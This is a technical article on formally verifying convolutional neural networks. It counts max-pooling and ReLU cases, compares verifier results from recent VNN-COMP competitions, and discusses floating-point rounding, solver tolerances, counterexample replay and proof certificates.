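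Most of the 16.8 million combinations cannot occur, because each window has 33 distinct regions rather than 64. Four separate windows therefore have 33⁴ = 1,185,921 combinations, about 7% of that total. The exchange removes most of these as well.

If the pixels can take any value, the convolution rules out no further cases. When the kernel's bottom-right weight is nonzero and we go through the kernel positions from left to right and top to bottom, each position covers a bottom-right pixel that no earlier position covered, so we can choose that pixel to give the output any value. If that weight is zero, the same argument works from another corner. All 625 cases therefore occur for some input, but a query confines the pixels to a small region, where some cases may not occur.

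### What the input region removes

Take the earlier kernel, with rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2) and bias 1, and an image with these rows:

- 1, 0, 2, 1, 3
- 3, 1, 0, 2, 1
- 0, 2, 1, 0, 2
- 2, 1, 3, 1, 0
- 1, 0, 1, 2, 1

The four pooling windows then contain these convolution outputs:

| Window | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | −3, 4 | 2, −2 |
| Top right | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |
| Bottom left | 1, −2 | 4, 6 |
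| Bottom right | −3, 4 | 1, −2 |

If every pixel can change by up to 0.4, every output can change by up to 2.4, so eight of the 16 outputs can change sign. The elimination rule for max-pooling leaves four candidates in the top-right window and two in each of the other three, which makes 2·4·2·2 = 32 combinations. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, no output can change sign, and only the top-right window has more than one candidate, its two 4s.

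| Maximum change per pixel | Unstable ReLUs | Cases with ReLUs first | Cases after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 16 | 16,777,216 | 625 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 8,192 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Even the count of 32 is too high. In the top-right window, the bottom-right output starts at 1 and would have to gain at least 3 on each of the two 4s to become the largest. Its gain on the upper 4 plus twice its gain on the lower 4 would then be at least 9. But the outputs share pixels, and writing this sum in terms of the pixels shows that it can't exceed 8.8. The bottom-right output can therefore never be the largest, which leaves at most 24 cases. Interval arithmetic can't rule this output out because it treats the outputs as unrelated, but a linear program that includes the convolution's equations can.

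### When pooling windows overlap

If pooling windows don't overlap, any input in one window can be the largest regardless of which inputs are largest in the others, but overlap can make some combinations impossible. Escobar, Gallardo and colleagues (2022) count the remaining combinations in *Enumeration of Max-Pooling Responses with Generalized Permutohedra*. They count linear regions, the full-dimensional pieces of input space on which the layer follows one affine formula, so they exclude combinations that occur only when inputs tie.

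The smallest interesting case has two 2×2 windows on a grid with two rows and three columns. Call the top row a, b, c and the bottom row d, e, f. The left window contains a, b, d and e, and the right one contains b, c, e and f, so they share b and e. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of choices, of which two are impossible:

- If the left window chooses b and the right one chooses e, then b > e and e > b.
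- If the left window chooses e and the right one chooses b, the same contradiction arises.

That leaves 14 regions. In general, two windows of k inputs that share m of them have k² − m(m − 1) regions, because the only contradictory combinations are those in which each window has a different shared input as its maximum. Windows that share only one input therefore have all k² regions. Two neighboring 3×3 windows at stride 2 share three inputs, so they have 81 − 6 = 75 regions.

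With more windows, a contradiction can involve several of them. Escobar and colleagues detect it with a directed graph, in which an arrow means "is larger than" and runs from each window's chosen input to every other input in that window. The combination has a region exactly when the graph has no cycle, since a cycle would make an input larger than itself. Without a cycle, the inputs can be put in an order that agrees with every arrow, and assigning them decreasing values in that order makes every choice correct.

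For example, number the cells of a 3×3 grid from 1 to 9 in reading order and use all four 2×2 windows at stride 1. Suppose the maximum is at cell 2 in the top-left window, 4 in the bottom-left, 8 in the bottom-right and 6 in the top-right. Any two of these choices are compatible, but all four together require x₂ > x₄ > x₈ > x₆ > x₂, which is impossible. Maxima at cells 1, 5, 9 and 6, in the same order of windows, are possible and occur when x₁ = 9, x₉ = 8, x₆ = 7, x₅ = 6 and all other cells are zero.

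Escobar and colleagues find that 150 of the 256 combinations have a region. Readers can check the total by hand because cell 5 lies in all four windows. If cell 5 has the largest value in one window, none of the other cells in that window can have the largest value in another.

| Windows that choose cell 5 | Combinations with a region |
|---|---|
| None | 3⁴ − 2 = 79 |
| One | 4 × 12 = 48 |
| Two neighbors | 4 × 4 = 16 |
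| Two diagonal opposites | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Three | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| All four | 1 |

In the first row, each window can select any of three other cells. The two exceptions are the cycle above and its reverse. For the second row, suppose only the top-left window selects 5. The top-right window can then select 3 or 6, the bottom-left 7 or 8, and the bottom-right 6, 8 or 9, which gives 2·2·3 = 12 combinations.

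The share of possible combinations shrinks as the grid grows, but their number still rises exponentially:

| Grid | Windows | Nominal combinations | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×2 | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 3×3 | 4 | 256 | 150 |
| 3×4 | 6 | 4,096 | 1,536 |
| 3×5 | 8 | 65,536 | 15,594 |

These counts also hold if a convolution comes first, provided that its outputs can take any combination of values, as in the 5×5 network.

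### Unstable units in trained networks

Tjeng and colleagues made the earliest large measurements, verifying five digit classifiers against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. A "provable bound" is a loss bound of the kind Wong and colleagues minimized in training. The number of "labels eliminated" is out of nine. All figures except the total number of ReLUs are averages per image.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels eliminated | Time (seconds) |
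|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, provable bound from linear programming | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46 |
| Small convolutional, provable bound from linear programming | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial images | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 136 |
| Two fully connected layers, adversarial images | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.7 |
| One fully connected layer, provable bound from semidefinite programming | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312 |

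The two small convolutional networks are the pair with identical architectures from the discussion of residual networks. Part of the 39-fold difference in their times comes from images on which the solver reached its 1,200-second limit. For the slower network, this happened on about 3% of the test images and probably accounts for about 36 of its average 136 seconds per image.

The number of unstable ReLUs explains solving time better than the total number of ReLUs does, but not fully. The large convolutional network and the last network in the table had similar numbers of unstable ReLUs, about 300. The last network has roughly a hundredth as many ReLUs in total, yet took almost seven times as long. Bounds eliminated none of its nine incorrect labels, so the solver had to compare the correct label with all of them.

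A search visits far fewer than 2^U cases, where U is the number of unstable ReLUs. On a network with 121 unstable ReLUs, 2^U is about 2.7 × 10³⁶, but the solver explored only about two search nodes per image because one relaxation can rule out many combinations of ReLU states.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) adds a step to NeuralSAT that tries to reduce the number of unstable units by proving more of them stable during the search. On 51 difficult digit problems, this step raised the number solved by 50% but took a noticeable share of the running time.

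Relusplitter, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, does the reverse. Its creators, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrite a network so that stable units become unstable while the function stays the same. A simple rewriting of this kind replaces ReLU(x), for x in [1, 3], with

2 + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x).

Both expressions equal x on this range, but the original ReLU is stable and the two new ones are not. The benchmark therefore makes a property harder to verify without changing what the network computes.

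### Exact methods that split sets

Exact reachability methods, such as the star-set method of Antal and colleagues, represent each case explicitly as a separate set. They follow every combination of cases that occurs, whereas a branch-and-bound verifier can discard a whole group of cases with one bound.

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) adapts star sets to images. An ImageStar's center and directions are themselves images. A convolution transforms the center and each direction separately, adding the bias only to the center. It therefore maps one ImageStar to another without splitting it, as do average pooling and batch normalization.

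Max-pooling can split one set of possible inputs into several. In the paper's example, a 4×4 image has one uncertain pixel with the value 4 + α, where α is between −2 and 2. The other pixels in its 2×2 window are 3, 2 and 0, so only the uncertain pixel or the 3 can be the largest. The method creates one set with α ≥ −1, where the output is 4 + α, and another with α ≤ −1, where the output is 3. The other three windows each have only one possible maximum, so the layer produces two sets.

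Finding the candidates can itself take a long time. Tran and colleagues estimate that computing exact ranges for every value in a 224×224 layer with 32 channels would take about ten hours at 0.01 seconds per linear program. Their tool first uses the ranges of the star set's coefficients to discard most candidates, then solves linear programs only for the rest.

Tran and colleagues ran the exact method on VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers with five max-pooling layers each. Each input set was a tiny segment of the line between an ordinary image of a bell pepper and one altered by an attack. VGG16 took 64 to 68 seconds in all 12 runs, while VGG19 took 67 to 1,770 seconds. Halfway toward the attacked image, doubling the segment's length raised VGG19's time from 234 to 1,770 seconds. They conclude that the size of the input set affects performance more than any other factor, and that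 existing methods scale to large networks only when this set is small.

The method in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) stores each set by its corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces. To compare two inputs of a pooling window, it checks which side of xᵢ = xⱼ each corner is on and splits the set if there are corners on both sides. This needs no linear program.

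Their worst case for a 2×2 window is eight sets, because finding the largest of the four values takes three comparisons with two outcomes each. There are more sets than values because different combinations of outcomes can lead to the same maximum. Rewriting a maximum with ReLUs produces surplus patterns in a similar way.

The table shows their exact results for a small color image in which one pixel could change. The counts cover the whole network, including its ReLUs.

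| Maximum change to the pixel | Output sets | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42,931 | 49 |
| 0.06 | 766,849 | 766 |
| 0.10 | 2,722,864 | 2,930 |

With the same network and layers, a change five times larger produced 63 times as many sets. The time grew almost in proportion, at roughly 1,000 sets per second.

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with the exact ImageStar method on 100 images, again changing one pixel. With changes of up to 0.01, both methods decided nearly every image, but ImageStars took 27,335 seconds in total and the new method took 5,241. With changes of up to 0.05, the new method decided all 100 images, while ImageStars decided only eight and ran into a 128-gigabyte memory limit. Representing each set more efficiently made larger regions practical, but the number of sets still grew.

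### What predicts difficulty better than layer type

An unstable unit costs little if the relaxation already proves the property, and a few unstable units can cost a lot if it doesn't. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, therefore measure five properties of each query:

- the smallest margin found by sampling, where the margin is the correct class's output minus the largest other output
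- the gap between that margin and its lower bound from interval arithmetic, relative to the margin
- the fraction of units that are unstable
- the number of clearly different local slopes of the margin found by sampling
- the effective gradient dimension, which is roughly the number of input values that the margin depends on

The effective dimension of a gradient g is (Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ². It is 1 for (3, 0, 0, 0) and 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1).

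They built 225 queries whose properties are known to hold and ran five verifiers on them and on two existing benchmarks. The fraction of unstable units had little effect on how often the verifiers timed out when the effective dimension was small. The existing benchmarks were hard for different reasons. In one, the last 16 queries had relative gaps of at least 200,000, far above the rest. In the other, a group of queries that at most two verifiers solved had effective dimensions above 1,000.

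One of their constructions shows that a network's size can matter very little. For x in [−1, 1], the expression 5 + ReLU(−1 − x) + ReLU(x − 1) always equals 5, because both ReLUs are stably inactive. If every input passes through such a function, each later unit receives a constant and is stable, however large the rest of the network is. Four of the verifiers solved all five queries of this kind in about 4 to 6 seconds on average, and the fifth did not support the format.

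Another construction pairs units that are each unstable but constrain each other. For x in [−2, 2], ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(1 − x) are both unstable, but they can't both be inactive. Their maximum is 1 + |x|, which is at least 1, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0. PyRAT solved all 14 queries built from such pairs, α,β-CROWN solved 13, NeuralSAT solved six and Marabou solved two. Difficulty therefore also depends on whether a verifier's bounds account for the relationship between units.

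The relative gap has a similar weakness, because it measures how loose interval arithmetic is, not how loose the verifier's own relaxation is. In the earlier two-ReLU query, the output z is at least −4, but the interval bound is −8. For the property z > −5, the smallest margin is 1 and its interval bound is −3, so the relative gap is 4. For z > −4.1, the relative gap is 40, yet the triangle relaxation proves both properties without a split.

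Troxell and colleagues leave residual networks to future work and don't study how many candidates remain in each pooling window. Before starting a search, a user can count those candidates and the unstable ReLUs with one pass of interval arithmetic, but has to repeat the pass for each input region. On the 5×5 network, the pass gives two cases for one query and 32 for another, even though the layers are the same.

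## How well do these translations hold up in working verifiers?

Four verifiers in the 2026 competition proved properties of a max-pooling network with 138 million parameters, and nine solved queries about residual networks with batch normalization. The table lists benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe as combining convolutions with other layers covered here. The "proved" and "counterexamples" columns show the results of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition. The last column counts the tools that solved at least one query.

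| Benchmark | Layers besides convolutions and ReLUs | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexamples | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | max-pooling | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual, batch normalization | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | residual, batch normalization | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 8 |
| Traffic signs | sign, max-pooling, batch normalization | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 3 |
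| Vision transformer | residual, batch normalization, softmax | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | residual, max-pooling, clipping | 100,000 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| Collins Aerospace | residual, max-pooling, leaky ReLU, squares | 1.8 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Proofs are a better test of a translation than counterexamples, which a tool can find just by running the network on many inputs. Max-pooling alone is no obstacle to proofs, since α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 properties. These range from allowing a change to one pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values.

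The traffic-sign networks combine batch normalization, sign functions and max-pooling, and no tool proved any of their 45 properties. α,β-CROWN showed that 36 of them are false, and the remaining nine may be false too.

The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet figures probably understate what the tools can do on ordinary images, because the benchmarks exclude images that a basic bound computation can verify and limit each query to 100 seconds.

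None of the layer lists includes layer normalization. The creators of the vision-transformer benchmark replaced it with batch normalization.

### Unsupported or out of time?

The results leave out any tool that timed out on every query in a benchmark, so it looks the same as a tool that never entered. The teams' own lists of benchmarks help to tell the two apart. Nine of the 13 tools entered VGG16, and five of those solved nothing. Seven entered the traffic signs benchmark, and four of those solved nothing. The lists don't show whether these tools ran out of time or failed on one of the operators.

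A few limits are documented:

- Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, supports fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and its team did not enter VGG16. It did solve 122 of the CIFAR-100 queries, so it evidently handles residual connections too.
- SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples by sampling, answers "unknown" above 21,201 inputs. VGG16 has seven times as many.
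- Agate could not handle operators whose output size depends on the input. It also could not read strict inequalities in the property file.

NNV and its successor n2v include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so their counts of "verified" results may include some that are not proofs.

Support widened between 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, compared with 13 in 2026. In 2025, VGG16 was in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted for. NeuralSAT entered only the regular track that year, so it skipped VGG16. In 2026, VGG16 moved to the regular track, and NeuralSAT solved 15 of the 18 queries.

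Among older tools, accepting a layer did not guarantee being able to verify it. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers. Of the five tools that ran on CPUs, only Marabou accepted max-pooling.

| Networks | Queries | Solved by at least one processor-based tool | Solved by at least one graphics-based tool |
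|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU only | 5,000 | 2,885 | 4,672 |
| ReLU and max-pooling | 500 | 5 | 192 |

The max-pooling row covers only five networks, which may have been unusually hard. Marabou came third in the 2024 competition but did not take part in 2025 or 2026, so the results from those years don't show whether its handling of max-pooling has improved.

### From model file to query

The competition stores networks in ONNX, a file format that lists a network's operators in order, with their weights and settings. An example file contains six operators: Conv, BatchNormalization, Relu, MaxPool, Flatten and Gemm (a fully connected layer). The convolution applies the earlier 2×2 kernel to a 3×3 input, and the normalization computes 3z − 8. One pooling window covers all four values, and the last layer subtracts 1. The property to check is that the output stays positive if no pixel changes by more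 than 0.1.

1. **Reading.** The parser looks up each operator and its settings, such as stride and padding. The operator's name isn't always enough. Mul is linear if one factor is a stored constant, but not if both factors depend on the input. A residual connection appears as an Add with two computed inputs.
2. **Folding and merging.** As before, folding the normalization into the convolution gives kernel rows (3, 6) and (−3, −6) and bias −5. Flatten only renumbers values, so it needs no constraint. Some export tools fold before they write the file, in which case the parser never sees a BatchNormalization operator.
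3. **Creating constraints.** The query gets nine input variables, four convolution outputs, four ReLU outputs, one maximum and one final output. That makes 19 variables, compared with 24 if every operator had its own. They are linked by five linear equations, four ReLUs and one four-way maximum.
4. **Simplifying.** The convolution outputs are −17, 4, −2 and −14, each give or take 1.8. Only the second ReLU is active, and the other three output 0, so the second input is always the maximum. All five piecewise-linear constraints disappear.

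What remains is one equation for the output:

y = 3x₂ + 6x₃ − 3x₅ − 6x₆ − 6.

The range of y is [1.2, 4.8], so y ≤ 0 is impossible and the query is UNSAT without any search. If pixels could change by 0.4, two ReLUs would stay unstable and the maximum would still have two candidates.

Wu and colleagues describe how Marabou simplifies constraints by repeatedly propagating bounds through all of them and removing each piecewise-linear constraint that has become linear. A better data structure made this pass about 60 times faster than in the first version. Marabou also eliminates constant variables and merges equal ones. Because this renumbers the remaining variables, it keeps a map from the old numbers to the new ones so it can turn a solution back into an input for the original network.

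### Where the query and the running network differ

All these steps are exact over the real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after almost every operation because it uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits.

The order of addition can change a neuron's output. Suppose a neuron adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, rounding each result to three significant digits. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and so does the sum after adding the second 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100.8 rounds to 101. If the next step subtracts 100 and applies a ReLU, the output is 0 in the first order and 1 in the second.

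Folding can matter too. Suppose that a layer multiplies x by 1.01 and the normalization after it multiplies by 1.01 again. At x = 1.6:

- The original layers compute 1.616, which rounds to 1.62, and then 1.6362, which rounds to 1.64.
- The folded weight is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02. The output is 1.632, which rounds to 1.63.
- The exact output is 1.63216.

At this input, the property "the output is below 1.635" is true in real arithmetic and for the folded network, but false for the original network as it runs.

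The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, so the errors are far smaller, but a large network performs many millions of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a 32-bit example with softsign, x/(1 + |x|). The function never decreases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

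The layers that are easiest to translate cause much of this trouble. Convolutions, average pooling, batch normalization and residual additions introduce rounding errors, while ReLU and max-pooling do not. Libraries also compute convolutions in different ways, some using Fourier transforms, and each method rounds differently. An ONNX file doesn't specify which method to use, so it doesn't fully determine the network's outputs.

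The same paper warns that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce. Researchers have also built networks that exploit rounding to make a verifier return wrong results.

### Verifying the code itself

One approach is to verify the program that runs the network, as mentioned earlier for layer normalization. The paper tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known correct answers. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest.

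Of these programs, 86 each check a single small layer, such as max-pooling, average pooling or one-dimensional convolution. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, which is far short of what verifying VGG16 would require. The benchmark joined the 2026 edition of the annual software verification competition, which may encourage progress. An earlier version led to large improvements in most tools within a year.

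A verifier can also guard against rounding errors in its own calculations, for example by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say its results remain sound in floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. They entered it in the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU, so this guarantee may not cover all of its results there.

### Solver tolerances

MILP solvers also introduce error because they accept solutions that slightly violate constraints. Bunel and colleagues got spurious counterexamples, which they traced to large big-M constants combined with the solver's tolerances.

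The ReLU encoding shows how this can happen. It includes the constraint y ≤ ua, where u is the upper bound on x and a should be 0 or 1. If the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as 0 and the bounds on x are a loose ±1,000,000, then at x = −1 the constraints allow y to reach 10, although the true output is 0. With bounds of ±4, the same tolerance allows y to reach only 0.00004. Tighter bounds therefore make the answer more reliable as well as faster to compute.

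False proofs are worse, because there is no counterexample to check. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports such a problem, discovered by a rival team, with Marabou on the vision-transformer benchmark. Marabou passed its constraints to Gurobi, which could return "infeasible" for queries where counterexamples were expected.

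In the 2026 results for this benchmark, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but its proofs need independent confirmation because it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The benchmark's creators also warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because they removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample.

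### Replaying counterexamples

The simplest safeguard is to run each reported counterexample through the original network. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked the constraints. This could turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right.

The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly inside the region. The organizers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing these files, and check the output:

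- If the output meets the negated property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct and overrules any tool that answered UNSAT.
- If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't count against other tools.

Verifiers lose 150 points for an incorrect answer and earn 10 for a correct one. Agate had 955 incorrect results in the regular track, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, of which 86 were on small fully connected text classifiers, so unusual layers were not the main cause. These counts include missing counterexamples. PyRAT and Vibecheck had no incorrect results. Vibecheck came second overall, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

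### Queries with known answers

Replay can't check an UNSAT answer. For that, the competition includes queries whose answers are known in advance.

One benchmark turns logical formulas into ReLU networks. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable and must be 0 or 1. The construction in the software verification paper enforces this with the equation x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0. The left side is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, but ½ at x = ½. Another part of the network computes an output that reaches 1 only if the formula is true. Half of the competition's 100 formulas are satisfiable.

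SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, gave 14 incorrect results on these queries, and CORA gave one. Rounding may explain some of these errors, because a valid solution has to meet the conditions exactly.

SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Its 2026 version has 60 queries on two networks, one of them residual.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
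|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN had no other incorrect results in the regular track. But these two networks contain only fully connected layers, convolutions, ReLUs, reshaping and a residual connection, so an error in a tool's max-pooling or batch normalization code would not show up in either benchmark.

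### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also support an UNSAT answer with a checkable certificate. Marabou's certificates are trees that record its case splits. Each leaf has multipliers that combine the linear equations into a single equation that the variables' bounds contradict.

The earlier two-ReLU query, with the negated property z ≤ −5, needs only two such cases. If the first ReLU is active, the equations combine to z + s₁ = 0. But z is at most −5 and s₁ is at most 4, so their sum is at most −1 and can't be 0. If the first ReLU is inactive, the same argument works with s₂. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, which it can do with exact fractions.

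These certificates work for max-pooling, leaky ReLU, absolute value and sign, but not for rounding or clipping. Wu and colleagues note that certificates don't yet work with some other features, including parallel solving.

*Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a modern solver for logical formulas. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that several independent checkers can read, and it can run in parallel. So far it supports only ReLUs. It also doesn't directly handle a disjunction in the property, so Isac and colleagues split each digit-classifier query into nine, one for each wrong label.

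On 180 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Picid proved 98 properties on a single processor core, while Marabou with proofs switched on proved 84. On the queries that every version solved, Picid took an average of 256 seconds to reach an UNSAT answer, and checking the proof took another 173. All the test networks were small, with at most 1,024 neurons.

Isac and colleagues say that Picid produced valid proofs in more than 99.9% of cases, but in their detailed results for the single-core version, 510 of 514 checked proofs (99.2%) were valid. Three had marked gaps, which Picid leaves when a step fails its own numerical check, and one was invalid. In one case, Picid wrongly answered UNSAT, and the gaps in its proof showed where the error could be.

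NeuralSAT also produces proofs, but its checker repeatedly calls a MILP solver, so the proofs rely on that solver being correct. Isac and colleagues expect NeuralSAT to be faster than Picid but to produce much less detailed proofs.

Picid's proofs start after preprocessing, and queries that preprocessing settles, such as the small ONNX example above, would get no proof. A certificate therefore shows that a set of constraints has no solution, but not that those constraints describe the network in the model file. Checking the certificate would not catch a flipped kernel, a wrong bias at a padded border or a reversed threshold for a negative γ.

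A user can test for such mistakes by computing bounds for the whole region, then fixing the inputs to one sample point and solving the query. This is quick, because fixed inputs determine almost every phase. The result should match the output of the original network up to rounding. If it doesn't, or if the query has no solution, the translation is wrong. ACT includes a related check that runs the network on sample inputs and looks for values outside the computed bounds. Neither test can rule out errors on inputs it didn't sample.
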